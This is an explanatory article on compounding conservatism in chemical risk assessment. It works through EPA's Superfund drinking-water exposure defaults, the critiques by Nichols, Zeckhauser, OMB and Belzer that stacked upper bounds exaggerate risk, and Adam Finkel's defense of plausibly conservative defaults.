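# Compounding conservatism: what happens when risk estimates multiply several upper-bound assumptions

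## How a risk estimate is built from default assumptions

Compounding conservatism is the increase in overall caution that comes from multiplying several numbers, each set on the high side. Some writers call it cascading conservatism or creeping safety. The term comes from risk assessment, which estimates how likely a hazard is to harm people and how badly. A conservative assumption is one that is more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. Much of the debate concerns chemicals. A body such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to estimate the risk from, say, a solvent in a well, usually without having measured most of what the estimate depends on.

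When assessors lack specific data, they use default assumptions, which are standard values or models. Without these, an assessment would stop at the first missing measurement, or two regional offices with the same facts could make different guesses and reach different answers. Many defaults are upper bounds, which are values the true one is unlikely to exceed, often a 95th percentile.

EPA (2004) separates estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. Assessors judge how large the risk is and how uncertain the estimate is, while managers decide how much protection to require after also considering cost, feasibility and the law.

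### The drinking-water equation

An estimate of cancer risk from a chemical is a product of three terms. The first is the concentration of the chemical in the water, soil or air. The second is the amount of that water, soil or air a person takes in each day per kilogram of body weight. The third is potency, the added lifetime cancer risk per unit of daily dose, which assessors also call the slope factor because it is the slope of the line that relates dose to risk. For drinking water:

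risk = concentration × exposure factor × potency

exposure factor = (litres per day × days per year × years) ÷ (body weight × averaging time in days)

EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund Volume I* (1991), written for the federal programme that cleans up contaminated sites, contains the best-known defaults for the exposure factor. They describe an adult who weighs 70 kg and drinks 2 litres of the local water a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years. That comes to 21,000 litres, or 300 litres per kilogram of body weight. For carcinogens, assessors spread the total over a 70-year lifetime of 25,550 days, which gives an exposure factor of about 0.0117 litres per kilogram per day.

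Suppose the well contains 0.01 milligrams of a chemical per litre, and the chemical's potency is 0.1 per milligram per kilogram per day. Both figures are invented. The daily intake is 0.01 × 0.0117, or 0.000117 milligrams per kilogram, and multiplying by the potency gives a risk of 0.0000117. EPA asks for one significant figure in its 1989 manual for Superfund assessors, so the assessor would report an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000.

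Averaging the dose over a lifetime assumes that a large dose over a short period does the same harm as a small dose spread over many years. Multiplying by a constant potency assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose. EPA uses the straight line only for risks below about 1 in 100 and a curve above that. For harms other than cancer, assessors average the dose over the period of exposure, so the number of years cancels out, and then compare the result with a dose they expect to be harmless.

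### Which inputs are cautious

Before 1989, assessors generally worked out two cases, an average one and an upper-bound one. EPA replaced them with a single case in the 1989 manual because the upper-bound figure could exceed any exposure possible at the site, while the average figure was lower than what much of the population might experience. The new case was the "reasonable maximum exposure", the highest exposure one could reasonably expect at the site. To estimate it, assessors combine upper-bound inputs with mid-range ones rather than setting every input high.

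| Input | Default | Kind of value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | from site samples | high-end estimate of an average | 95% upper confidence limit on the mean |
| Water drunk | 2 litres a day | high-end | close to the 90th percentile |
| Days a year | 350 | high-end | assumed 15 days away from home |
| Years at one address | 30 | high-end | 90th percentile |
| Body weight | 70 kg | average | average adult |
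| Averaging time | 70 years | policy choice | conventional lifetime |
| Potency | differs by chemical | high-end, resting on policy choices | often a 95% upper confidence limit from animal data |

Some of these numbers did not start out as percentiles. The military first used 2 litres a day to calculate how many tank trucks of water it needed, and EPA noted in 1991 that the figure "happens to be" close to the 90th percentile. The 350 days replaced an earlier 365, which people inside and outside the agency had criticized as too conservative. EPA looked for data on how many days people spend at home, but the surveys it found recorded how long pleasure trips lasted and not how often people took them, so it used the common assumption of two weeks' holiday a year. Only the 30 years came directly from data, which covered how long people live in one home.

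The default body weight is an average to avoid compounding cautious assumptions. A lighter person gets a larger dose per kilogram from the same amount of water, so a fully cautious assessor would pair the highest water intake with the lowest body weight. EPA rejected that pairing in 1989 because the smallest person is unlikely to drink the most.

The concentration is an upper bound on an average. Over decades a resident is exposed to something like the average level, but assessors have only a limited number of samples from which to estimate it. They therefore use the upper confidence limit, a figure that the true average is unlikely to exceed. This is not the 95th percentile of the samples. On a one-acre site with 300 samples, the limit will be close to the measured average, but with three samples it may be far above it. If the limit is higher than the highest measurement, assessors use the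 highest measurement instead.

Potency is often an upper confidence limit too. It usually comes from studies of animals given far higher doses than any resident would receive. Estimating the effect of low doses from those results requires a model as well as data, and this step involves policy choices. Because of the potency term, EPA describes the final risk figure as an upper bound, meaning that it is reasonably confident the true risk is no higher and thinks it is likely to be lower.

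The defaults have since changed, but their combined effect is similar. Stalcup (2014), in *Human Health Evaluation Manual, Supplemental Guidance*, raised water intake to 2.5 litres and adult body weight to 80 kg, and cut the time at one address to 26 years. With these values, the same formula gives an exposure factor of about 0.0111, only 5% below the old one. EPA's handbook of exposure data had recommended 95th percentiles for water intake and for residence time, which would have raised residence time to 33 years. The Superfund assessors made a policy choice to stay with the 90th percentiles. According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Update of Standard Default Exposure Factors* (2015), they did so to keep "the historic mix of upper-bound and mid-range values". The handbook had also recommended a lifetime of 78 years, which would have lowered the factor by a further tenth,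 but the assessors left it at 70 while the handbook's office reconsidered the figure.

### From single values to distributions

The 1 in 100,000 above is a point estimate, a single risk figure computed from one chosen value for each input. People differ on every input, and a distribution describes how the values vary. Dawoud and Purucker (1996) collected distributions for this equation in *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models*, while working for the US Department of Energy's clean-up programme at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

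Dawoud and Purucker used a lognormal distribution for the amount of water an adult drinks. This distribution is lopsided, with a long tail to the right, but the logarithms of its values form a symmetrical bell curve. The width of that bell is the log standard deviation, written sigma, and a larger sigma means a longer tail. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the population falls. In Dawoud and Purucker's distribution, the 50th percentile, or median, is about 1.1 litres a day. EPA's 2 litres is at about the 88th percentile, and the 95th percentile is about 2.5 litres.

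The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 1.26 litres, above the median, because a minority of people who drink a lot of water raise it. The effect is much stronger for years at one address, where sigma is about 0.95, compared with about 0.49 for water. The median residence time is a little over 7 years and the mean is 11.4, so roughly two households in three stay for less than the mean. EPA's 30 years falls at about the 93rd percentile of this curve. A lognormal curve has no upper limit, and this one implies that about one household in 120 stays for more than 70 years, which is some reason to doubt its far tail.

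Residence time also shows the difference between variability and uncertainty, which people in this debate often confuse. Variability is real difference between people, places or times, while uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a true value. The survey analysis that Dawoud and Purucker relied on gave homeowners a standard deviation of 13.7 years, which is variability, because some families move after two years and some never do, and more research won't change that. It also gave a standard error of 3.9 years on the 11.4-year mean, which is uncertainty, because a bigger survey would shrink it. Average residence time also differs by group, from 2.4 years for renters to 17.3 for farm households, with 4.6 for all households together. Dawoud and Purucker chose homeowners, so their curve is already shifted towards longer stays than a typical household's.

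A Monte Carlo simulation combines the distributions. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* (2001) defines it as repeated sampling from the input distributions to calculate a range of risks. In the drinking-water case, the computer picks one value at random from each curve. It might draw someone who weighs 75 kg and drinks 1.1 litres a day, 340 days a year, for 7 years, which gives an exposure factor of about 0.0014. The next person might weigh 62 kg and drink 2.6 litres a day, 350 days a year, for 34 years, which gives a factor of about 0.0195, well above EPA's. After thousands of draws, the computer sorts the results, and the assessor can read off the median, the mean or any percentile and see where the point estimate falls. In Dawoud and Purucker's simulation, EPA's default factor fell slightly above the 97.5th percentile.

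### What the critics claim

The usual objection to multiplying default assumptions is that it produces risk estimates far above anything plausible. This objection combines three claims, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

Critics say the final estimate is improbable because it lies so far out in the distribution that the true value almost never reaches it. According to their argument as reported in EPA (2004), combining two defaults set at the 95th percentile gives a result above the 99th percentile, and combining three gives one above the 99.9th. Whether the percentile rises that fast depends on how widely each input spreads. EPA intends its estimates to be high, so a high percentile is not by itself a mistake. Its 2001 guidance on simulation lets a manager choose the reasonable maximum from anywhere between about the 90th and the 99.9th percentile of risk, so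 a critic has to show that the estimate lies above that range to show an error by EPA's own standard. The criticism also depends on whether the distribution describes variability among people or uncertainty about the true value. A figure that exceeds the exposure of 99 residents in 100 may still be correct for the hundredth, whereas a figure at the 99th percentile of uncertainty has a 1 in 100 chance of being too low for everybody.

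The estimate is large compared with one based on means. Using the mean of every input instead of the default gives an exposure factor of about 0.0022, a little under a fifth of 0.0117. Inputs at similar percentiles can raise the estimate by very different amounts. In Dawoud and Purucker's distribution for days spent at home, EPA's 350 days is at about the 94th percentile, almost the same as the 30 years of residence. But 350 days is only 18% more than the mean of its distribution, while 30 years is 2.6 times the mean of its own.

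The mean can lie above a high percentile. EPA (2004) gives the example of 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but the mean is 19.5 (EPA misplaces the decimal point and prints 1.947) because one sample accounts for most of the total. An assessor who replaced the 95th percentile with the mean to be less conservative would raise this estimate almost twentyfold. EPA grants that such cases are rare in its work, but they show why a critic who calls an estimate too large has to say what they are comparing it with. The usual choice is the mean, because comparing expected costs and benefits requires it.

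**The third claim is that the estimate leads to bad decisions.** Dawoud and Purucker argue that the default factors can cost a great deal of money because crews end up cleaning sites to levels far stricter than the programme's goal of protecting 90 to 95% of the people exposed. The first two claims are not enough to establish this. If a clean-up is cheap and a missed hazard would be deadly, an estimate five times the mean may lead to the same decision as the mean. If the manager knows the figure is high and allows for it, the exaggeration may not affect the decision. An inflated estimate does damage when it puts a site over a threshold for action that a realistic estimate would not have crossed, and the money spent there would have prevented more harm elsewhere. Showing that takes evidence about costs, alternatives, and how managers use the estimates, none of which appears in the risk equation.

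## The case that stacked upper bounds mislead regulators

*The Perils of Prudence* (1986), by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, combined these three claims into a single argument against EPA. Nichols taught public policy and Zeckhauser political economy at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, and their article condensed a technical paper of the same year, *The Dangers of Caution*. They did not object to a regulator choosing to spend heavily on safety, but they did object to hiding that choice in the risk estimate, where each assumption looks prudent by itself and nobody sees their combined effect.

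In September 1986, EPA issued guidelines instructing its staff to look for a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk rather than a best estimate. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, most senior officials knew the figures they received were upper bounds but rarely saw the range of plausible estimates or the most likely one, and few realized how many upward adjustments a figure contained. EPA's own cancer assessors admitted that the plausible lower bound was zero in most cases.

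### The stages of a cancer assessment

EPA's assessors first estimated how much of a chemical escapes into the environment. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, which few do, and that a new dye would stay in use for 40 years, more than three times the average. In the late 1970s EPA gave high priority to benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical. Its estimate of those emissions was then about five times its final estimate.

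The assessors then estimated how much of the chemical reaches people. For the benzene plants, they used weather data from Pittsburgh, where EPA itself said the conditions that produce the highest ground-level concentrations are common. Industry critics recalculated the estimates with local weather for each plant and concluded that EPA's figures were more than 50% too high on average. EPA also reported a "maximum individual risk", which assumes that a person spends an entire life outdoors at the point of highest pollution. Most estimates for polluted groundwater ignored the chance that somebody would discover the pollution and switch to another supply.

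The weakest stage was estimating cancer risk from exposure, which meant extrapolating from high doses to low ones. EPA used a straight line. In nearly all the alternative models, risk falls faster than dose, and no experiment can show which model is right. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that at the doses that matter to regulators, the straight line often gives a risk hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives do.

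Where a study had tested several doses, EPA fitted a polynomial, with one term proportional to the dose, another to its square, and so on. At low doses the linear term dominates. For this term, EPA used the largest value that the data could not rule out at the 95% confidence level. This usually made the risk estimate two or three times higher than the best-fitting value would have. If the best-fitting value was zero, the increase could be several orders of magnitude. Without a linear term, risk falls at least with the square of the dose, so a dose a thousand times lower carries a risk at least a million times lower. With even a small linear term, risk at low doses falls only in proportion to the dose. Nichols and Zeckhauser granted that the best-fitting value also has problems, because slight changes in the data can change it greatly.

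Assessors also had to convert doses from rodents to people, by either body weight or body surface area. EPA chose surface area, which always gives the higher risk. Surface area grows more slowly than weight, and the two methods give risks that differ by roughly the cube root of the ratio of human to animal weight. A 70 kg person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a 30 g mouse, so the risks differ by a factor of about 13. For rats the factor is about 6. Nichols and Zeckhauser found little in the evidence to favour either method.

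EPA counted benign tumours along with malignant ones because benign tumours may become malignant. Most never do, and Nichols and Zeckhauser compared the practice to blaming cancer for every death in which an autopsy finds a tumour of any kind. EPA also took its figures from the most sensitive strain and sex of animal, mainly to allow for sensitive people. Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that the population also includes people of average and low sensitivity, who belong in any estimate of its overall risk.

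The figures for these steps come from different chemicals, so one cannot simply multiply them together. The article gives the most figures for benzene. EPA based its potency figure for benzene on studies of exposed workers. Two of the agency's own analysts argued that this figure was four times too high, and a physician retained by industry argued that it was ten times too high. If the correction for local weather was also right, the combined overstatement was at least 6-fold by the analysts' estimate and at least 15-fold by the physician's. That would be real compounding, but it depends partly on critics paid by industry, and EPA itself had by then corrected the fivefold error in emissions.

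### From 32-fold to a million-fold

The article's best-known number comes from a hypothetical risk estimate that multiplies five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value. The estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk, whatever the shape of the distributions, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. The example is not evidence that any EPA assessment doubled five factors. The Superfund exposure factor for drinking water, which mixes high and average inputs, is about five times the figure based on means.

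Four years later the White House took up the argument in the Office of Management and Budget's *Regulatory Program of the United States Government* (1990). In it, the office that reviews agencies' rules for the president criticized risk assessment, drawing repeatedly on Nichols and Zeckhauser. The office argued that cautious assumptions may overstate likely risks by several orders of magnitude, that they take the choice of a safety margin away from the officials responsible for it, and that they direct money to trivial cancer risks while larger dangers go unaddressed.

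The budget office repeated the 32-fold calculation and then extended it to ten doublings, which give a factor of more than 1,000. It reasoned that assessments usually have many more than ten steps, and that many of those steps are off by more than a factor of ten, so the result will often exceed the most likely value by "one million or more". It named no assessment in which this had happened. It also changed its basis for comparison, starting from assumptions at twice the *expected* value but comparing the result to the *most likely* value. The most likely value is usually the lower of the two, so the switch makes the exaggeration look bigger.

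The largest figure based on a real chemical is for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that a group of decision analysts estimated its risk using two options for each of three choices: a linear or nonlinear dose-response curve, scaling doses from animals to humans by surface area or by weight, and mouse or rat data. The highest estimate, which standard EPA procedure would have produced, was 35,000 times the lowest. The effects of the three choices multiply, but they differ greatly in size. Scaling contributes a factor of about 13, which leaves roughly 2,700 for the curve and the choice of animal, and the curve probably accounts for most of that.

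Nichols and Zeckhauser said that science could not determine which set of assumptions was best. The factor of 35,000 therefore measures how far the estimates disagree, not how far the highest one lies above the truth. Later versions lost this distinction. The budget office still called it a range of plausible estimates, but used it to illustrate the gap between upper bounds and expected values. Then Richard Belzer, a staff economist in the part of the budget office that reviews regulations, wrote in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991) that the upper bound exceeds the expected value by a factor of about 35,000.

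Belzer's version does not follow from the range. Three choices with two options each give eight estimates, and if the highest has a one in eight chance of being right, the expected value is at least an eighth of it. For the upper bound to be 35,000 times the expected value, it could have no more than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, and nobody had shown that. Belzer made the same change to a figure for dioxin. The budget office had compared EPA's upper bound with the "most likely" estimate and found a ratio of up to 5,000, which Belzer gave as the ratio to the expected value.

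Belzer gives a clear example of what he called a "cascade of biases". Assessors assumed that an adult drinks 2 litres of tap water a day, all of it from the contaminated source, for 70 years. By his figures, the average adult drinks 1.4 litres of all beverages a day, less than half of it water, spends more than half of the waking day away from home, and lives at one address for nine years. He estimated that the assumptions together overstated average exposure more than 50-fold. They exceed his figures by factors of at least 2.9, 2 and 7.8, which multiply to about 44, so his estimate is roughly right if his inputs are. But his water figure is doubtful. Dawoud and Purucker's distribution has a mean of 1.26 litres of water a day, which would reduce the 44 to about 25.

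The largest of the three, years at one address, also matters less than it seems. A shorter stay lowers each resident's risk, but if risk rises linearly with dose, it doesn't change the total number of cancers, because the next family to move in drinks from the same well.

When agencies lack data on pesticide residues, they commonly assume that farmers treat the entire crop and that food carries the highest residue the law allows, and these two assumptions multiply. According to the budget office, EPA cut its upper-bound estimate of captan's cancer risk by a factor of 100 when it replaced its original assumptions with real-world data. EPA thought even the new figure was probably too high, partly because the feeding studies assumed that farm animals lived largely on high-residue feeds such as almond hulls and raisin waste. The captan case is the best evidence in the critique that cautious exposure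 assumptions can produce a large error in practice, although the office did not say how much each assumption contributed.

Other examples depend on a single choice. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration assessed cadmium, it compared seven combinations of data and model. The estimates ran from 0 to 153 extra cancers per 10,000 workers, and the agency based its proposal on the combination that gave 106. The range comes from the choice of data set and curve, and the agency did not choose the highest estimate. Belzer also added up EPA's risk figures for the chemicals in wood-preserving waste and got a lifetime cancer risk of 42, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. That error comes from applying a straight-line formula far above the low risks it is meant for, not from stacking upper bounds.

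### When the exaggeration is uneven

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection was that the exaggeration varies from one risk to the next. If every estimate were 32 times too high, officials could still rank risks correctly. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B's estimated risk is then two and a half times A's. A regulator who believes the estimates will control B more strictly, and if the two are rival pesticides, banning B will increase the use of A.

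Uniform guidelines do not solve this, because they inflate some risk estimates more than others. If assessors always use the most sensitive species, the bias grows with the number of species tested, so a well-studied chemical tends to look worse than a neglected one. Counting benign tumours also inflates the estimates unevenly, because chemicals differ in the mix of tumours they cause. The bias varies even more between types of hazard. Road deaths are well documented, and in the debate over air bags people considered two estimates very far apart if they differed by a factor of two. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. An agency that takes the top of each range will therefore exaggerate the least understood risks the most.

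A single default that overstates risk more for some chemicals than for others can reverse their ranking, and multiplying several such defaults makes the problem worse. If each of five steps overstates the risk by a factor of one to two, the total overstatement can differ by up to 32 times from one chemical to another.

The article's main real case is EPA's 1985 decision to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. Critics warned that removing lead would probably increase benzene, a carcinogen, but EPA's estimate was high for benzene and low for lead. EPA based the benzene estimate on workers exposed to several hundred parts per million, extrapolated in a straight line down to the few parts per billion in ordinary air, and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only harms that studies had found at or near current levels of exposure. It left out damage to children below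 the official danger level, although many studies suggested such damage occurred, and it counted heart disease only in white men aged 40 to 59 because the best data covered them.

EPA went ahead with the lead rule anyway. It thought the rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men, while its cautious estimate for benzene from service stations was fewer than four cancer cases a year. Further analysis also indicated that benzene emissions would probably fall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded fuel. EPA did treat the two risks unequally, but the gap between them was too wide for this to change the decision. A good part of the unequal treatment also came from what EPA left out of the lead estimate, rather than from stacked upper bounds.

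The budget office looked for cases in which caution had done harm or was about to. In one, EPA had proposed limits on sewage sludge meant to keep the upper-bound risk to the most exposed person to 1 in 100,000. By the office's account, the limits would have prevented 0.2 cancer cases caused by burying sludge or spreading it on land, but caused 2 by diverting sludge to incinerators. If those figures are right, the proposal was bad, but mainly because it focused on protecting a single hypothetical person and didn't account for where the sludge would go instead.

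The office's other case was the government's ban on ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that killed moulds that produce aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen. The office reported that the aflatoxin in one peanut butter sandwich carries about 75 times the cancer risk of a day's dietary exposure to the fumigant. But the comparison omits the most important figure, how much aflatoxin increased after the ban. The office said only that the ban "may have" made the problem worse.

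Nichols and Zeckhauser cited as evidence John Morrall's review of many rules, which found that rules aimed at cancer tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. We would expect this if they were right, but it has another possible explanation. Some laws, such as the Delaney clause on cancer-causing food additives, did not let agencies weigh costs. Rules made under such a law could cost a great deal per life saved even if the agency's risk estimates were perfect.

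### The expert review and the campaign over waste sites

In March 1991 the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis funded and organized a workshop in Boston to give the White House critique its first peer review. Evans, Graham and colleagues (1992), in *Summary of Workshop to Review an OMB Report on Regulatory Risk Assessment*, described the relationship between the budget office and the agencies as adversarial, and reported how 15 invited experts and 35 other participants judged the critique. The discussion supported much of it, including the points that agencies gave a false impression of precision, that their cancer estimates contained hidden safety margins of different sizes, and that these differences might well distort priorities.

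The workshop criticized the evidence more strongly. Evans and colleagues noted that the critique made misleading and incorrect statements about biology and statistics, and didn't mention reasons why cancer risks might be underestimated. They also noted that it relied on selected examples instead of a random sample of assessments. Such examples can show that large exaggeration happens, but not how often. The critique also didn't identify the dangers that the government was supposedly neglecting, so its charge of misplaced priorities is incomplete.

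By 1993 the dispute had reached Superfund, where the companies that pay for clean-ups had a direct interest in lower risk estimates. That April a coalition of businesses and insurers, including Dow Chemical, General Electric and Boeing, called for an overhaul of the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Businesses Seek Overhaul of Toxic-Waste Cleanup Law* (1993). In June an industry group, the Hazardous Waste Cleanup Project, published *Exaggerating Risk*, which argued that EPA inflated the danger of waste sites by combining overestimates of exposure with overestimates of toxicity.

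A more technical version of this argument came from two companies, Alceon and Environ. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* judged EPA by its own goal of protecting 90 to 95% of the people exposed, and argued that the agency's guidance on methods and exposure factors distorted that goal.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, examined the complaint for a Senate subcommittee. *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (Hembra, 1993) describes a metal-treating site in Michigan where chemicals had leaked into groundwater too shallow to use for drinking. EPA found a significant risk when it assumed that people would one day live there and drink the water, but none when it assumed the land would stay industrial. Because EPA eventually adopted the industrial assumption, it required only monitoring and deed restrictions instead of a cleanup, over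 the state's objections.

Hembra considered the charge that Superfund stacks upper-bound assumptions and concluded that the mix of average and high inputs in its guidance would give a "conservative, but not extreme" picture of exposure. His office had not checked how closely assessors followed that guidance.

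## The case for cautious defaults and against the charge of exaggeration

Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, gave the fullest answer to the critics. In a 1989 magazine article, a short version of his law-review paper *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, he argued that experts had accepted the charge of exaggeration too uncritically. He then joined a National Research Council committee that reviewed EPA's methods for Congress. Its members disagreed about how EPA should choose its default assumptions, and they asked Finkel to write up one side.

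Finkel argued for plausible conservatism in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the committee's 1994 report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. Plausible conservatism is the policy of choosing, among the assumptions that scientists find plausible, one at the cautious end. Two other members, Roger McClellan and Warner North, replied in a second appendix, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. By the time Finkel wrote *Who's Exaggerating?* (1996), he was no longer a neutral party, because he was director of health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

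### Unequal errors and the taxi to the airport

In *Exaggerating Risk*, the industry group behind the Superfund campaign compared EPA's estimates to inflated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport, near Washington. Finkel thought the example supported caution. A traveller who arrives 10 minutes early wastes 10 minutes, but one who arrives 10 minutes late misses the plane. Suppose she also doesn't know whether the airline will have a dozen ticket agents and no queue, or one agent and a 20-minute queue. She will allow for the full 20 minutes, rather than something in between, as long as the queue is plausible.

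Errors about risk are similarly unequal. If assessors overestimate a risk, society spends more on it than it would if it knew the true risk, and if they underestimate it, more people die than society would have accepted. Finkel argued that the public minds underestimation more, citing the law as evidence. The Clean Air Act requires "an ample margin of safety", and in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) a federal appeals court wrote that regulators must act to prevent harm even when they are not certain it will happen. Regulators cannot avoid the choice by waiting for better data, because waiting leaves the current risk in place.

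Finkel denied that caution puts lives above money. He argued that society could decide to spend a dollar or a billion dollars to save a life, and caution would affect only whether later errors tend to overstate or understate the risk. A critic can answer that if society has already decided what a life is worth, it needs only the mean risk, and giving extra weight to underestimation counts safety twice.

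In the taxi example, suppose each minute late is 19 times as bad for the traveller as each minute of waiting. She then does best on average by leaving early enough to be on time in 95 trips out of 100. If each minute late is 999 times as bad, she should aim for 999 trips in 1,000. So a high percentile can be justified when one error is worse than the other, but every percentile implies a particular weighting. If assessors mean to stop at the 95th percentile and multiplied upper bounds carry them to the 99.9th, they are weighting underestimation about 50 times more heavily than they intended. The traveller also makes one allowance for the whole trip. If she separately assumed the worst plausible traffic, the worst queue and the longest walk to the gate, she would have a long wait on most trips.

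McClellan and North replied that, instead of a single number, the traveller would want to hear that the drive normally takes about 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of traffic adding another 10 to 30, and that the chance of it taking over an hour is below 5%. She could then choose her own margin. Finkel answered that he wanted distributions too and had never proposed reporting one number. The two sides agreed more on this point than their appendices suggest, and disagreed mainly over which models should produce the distribution.

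A harder objection is that overestimating risk can also cause deaths. Finkel considered the theory that expensive regulation harms health by making people poorer. He called the data controversial and said the effect would at most partly offset the direct harm of regulating too little. But if the budget office's figures are right, the sewage-sludge proposal would have caused cancers directly, by sending sludge to incinerators. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, published by the National Academies, concludes more generally that conservative assumptions protect people under some reasonable assumptions but not under others. The taxi analogy leaves out the harm that caution can cause, because arriving early for one flight doesn't make anyone miss another.

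Finkel also argued that "best estimates" contain value judgements of their own. An assessor who reports the most likely value maximizes the chance of being right but ignores the size of any error. Choosing the median makes overestimates and underestimates equally likely, regardless of their size. Choosing the mean accounts for size but counts overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, disputed the broader claim that assessors have a duty to weigh the consequences of error when they choose a value or a model. He argued that this claim treats risk assessment as a series of hypothesis tests, which neither describes well what assessors do nor offers a good guide to what they should do.

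### Prudence and misestimation

Finkel thought critics who called an estimate "too conservative" often confused two different complaints. Suppose an assessor aims for the 95th percentile of uncertainty. A critic who would prefer the 80th disagrees with the assessor about values. But if the estimate actually lies at the 99.9th percentile, the assessor has made a mistake, and even someone who shares the assessor's values should object. Finkel called the deliberate choice prudence and the mistake misestimation. He defended prudence and said there was little evidence that EPA's estimates lay markedly above the 95th or 99th percentile.

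The distinction resolves much of the argument, but not the charge of compounding, which is a charge of misestimation. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that officials did not know how many upward adjustments their figures contained. Finkel had accepted in 1989 that multiplying upper bounds gives a more extreme one, but he argued that the result may still be reasonable, since the mean of a lopsided distribution can lie above a high percentile.

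Finkel was willing to give up some cautious assumptions. Assessors often placed the most exposed person at the boundary of a chemical plant, downwind 24 hours a day, even when data could easily have shown that nobody lived there. By contrast, he considered it ordinary prudence to use an upper confidence limit on potency. He compared this to a baseball player who normally gets a hit one time in three but starts the season with one hit in 20 attempts. The player would resist a pay cut by arguing that 20 attempts are too few to show he has got worse. Likewise, if 5 of 50 rats develop tumours, the best estimate of the probability is 1 in 10, but Finkel saw this as only weak evidence that the true probability isn't several times higher.

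That is too strong for the dose the rats received. If the true probability were 1 in 5, about one such experiment in 20 would produce five tumours or fewer, and if it were 3 in 10, fewer than one in 1,000 would. The player has a better case than the assessor because he can point to earlier seasons, while a newly tested chemical has no earlier results. Finkel's argument is stronger at low doses, where the assessor has to extrapolate. His appendix cites an analysis in which random sampling error alone, with the dose-response model fixed, left a chemical's potency uncertain across five orders of magnitude.

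Finkel limited his defense by distinguishing the level of conservatism, or how unlikely the true value is to exceed the estimate, from the amount, or how far the estimate lies above the central value. If physicists' best estimate of the speed of light were 186,300 miles a second and their 99th percentile were 186,301, using the higher figure would be conservative at a high level but by a trivial amount. EPA could therefore hold the level constant and expect the amount to shrink as knowledge improved. This is a good reply to the fear that cautious defaults lock in exaggeration forever, but it also supports the critics' point that caution exaggerates the least understood risks most.

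The other distinction is between uncertainty and variability. Finkel recommended his principle for uncertainty but not for variability, where a regulator has to decide whom to protect. His defence therefore mostly concerns the choice of scientific models. It does not show that EPA should protect a person who drinks 2 litres of water a day and lives in the same place for 30 years, and the Superfund dispute was about figures of this kind.

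### What assessments leave out

Finkel argued that real assessments mix cautious, neutral and incautious assumptions, rather than pushing the estimate up at every step as the image of a cascade suggests. In 1989 he cited studies showing that EPA's models of how pollutants spread through air and water often underestimated concentrations, especially over complicated terrain. The committee's main report, in *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, raised a similar doubt about EPA's screening methods. Assessors use these methods to dismiss trivial risks with little effort, so the methods have to err on the high side, and the committee was not sure that they did.

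Finkel gave most weight to two omissions:

- **Indirect exposure.** Solvents evaporate from hot tap water, and people breathe the vapour in the shower. Assessors commonly left out such routes, although Finkel said they often account for most of the exposure. The drinking-water equation counts only the water a person swallows.
- **Differences in susceptibility.** Assessors treated people as if they all responded to a carcinogen alike, as inbred laboratory rodents nearly do. Finkel thought it likely that people differ widely.

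In 1994 he added the possibility of unknown factors, such as chemicals that reinforce each other's effects or cause harm in ways nobody has looked for. He granted that such factors could raise or lower the risk, but thought more of them would raise it.

The critics' best reply is that a list of omissions shows the direction of the error but not its size. EPA's default exposure factor for drinking water is about five times the figure based on means. If the average person took in as much of a chemical from the shower as from drinking, and the chemical was equally potent by both routes, the true average dose would double and the default would still be two and a half times too high. Susceptibility could matter more, because somebody ten times as sensitive as average, with average exposure from drinking, would face twice the risk that the default exposure implies. But if risk rises in a straight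 line with dose, differences in susceptibility do not change the total number of cancers, so long as the average person is as sensitive as the assessor assumed. Omitting susceptibility is therefore a serious problem for a regulator who wants to protect sensitive people, but much less serious for one comparing total costs and benefits.

Finkel also questioned the data that critics wanted to use instead. Belzer had objected to the assumption that people live in one place for 70 years when the average was nine. Finkel wrote that, for air pollution, a figure of about seven years is based on far more data than the 70-year assumption, but it measures how long people stay in one home rather than how long they are exposed. The country has thousands of sources of toxic air pollutants, so a family that moves away from one may well settle near another that emits the same chemical or a similar one. To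 estimate lifetime risk, an assessor would need to know how exposure before a move relates to exposure after it. This argument is sound for a nationwide standard but weaker for a single polluted well, because cleaning up that well doesn't affect the water at the family's next address.

### Why new research usually lowers the estimate

By 1989, every change EPA had proposed to its official risk estimates was a reduction, generally by a factor of about ten. The chemicals included arsenic, dioxin and the solvent methylene chloride. In all the committee's examples from the following years, replacing a default with better data also lowered the estimate. A critic would naturally conclude that the defaults had been too high.

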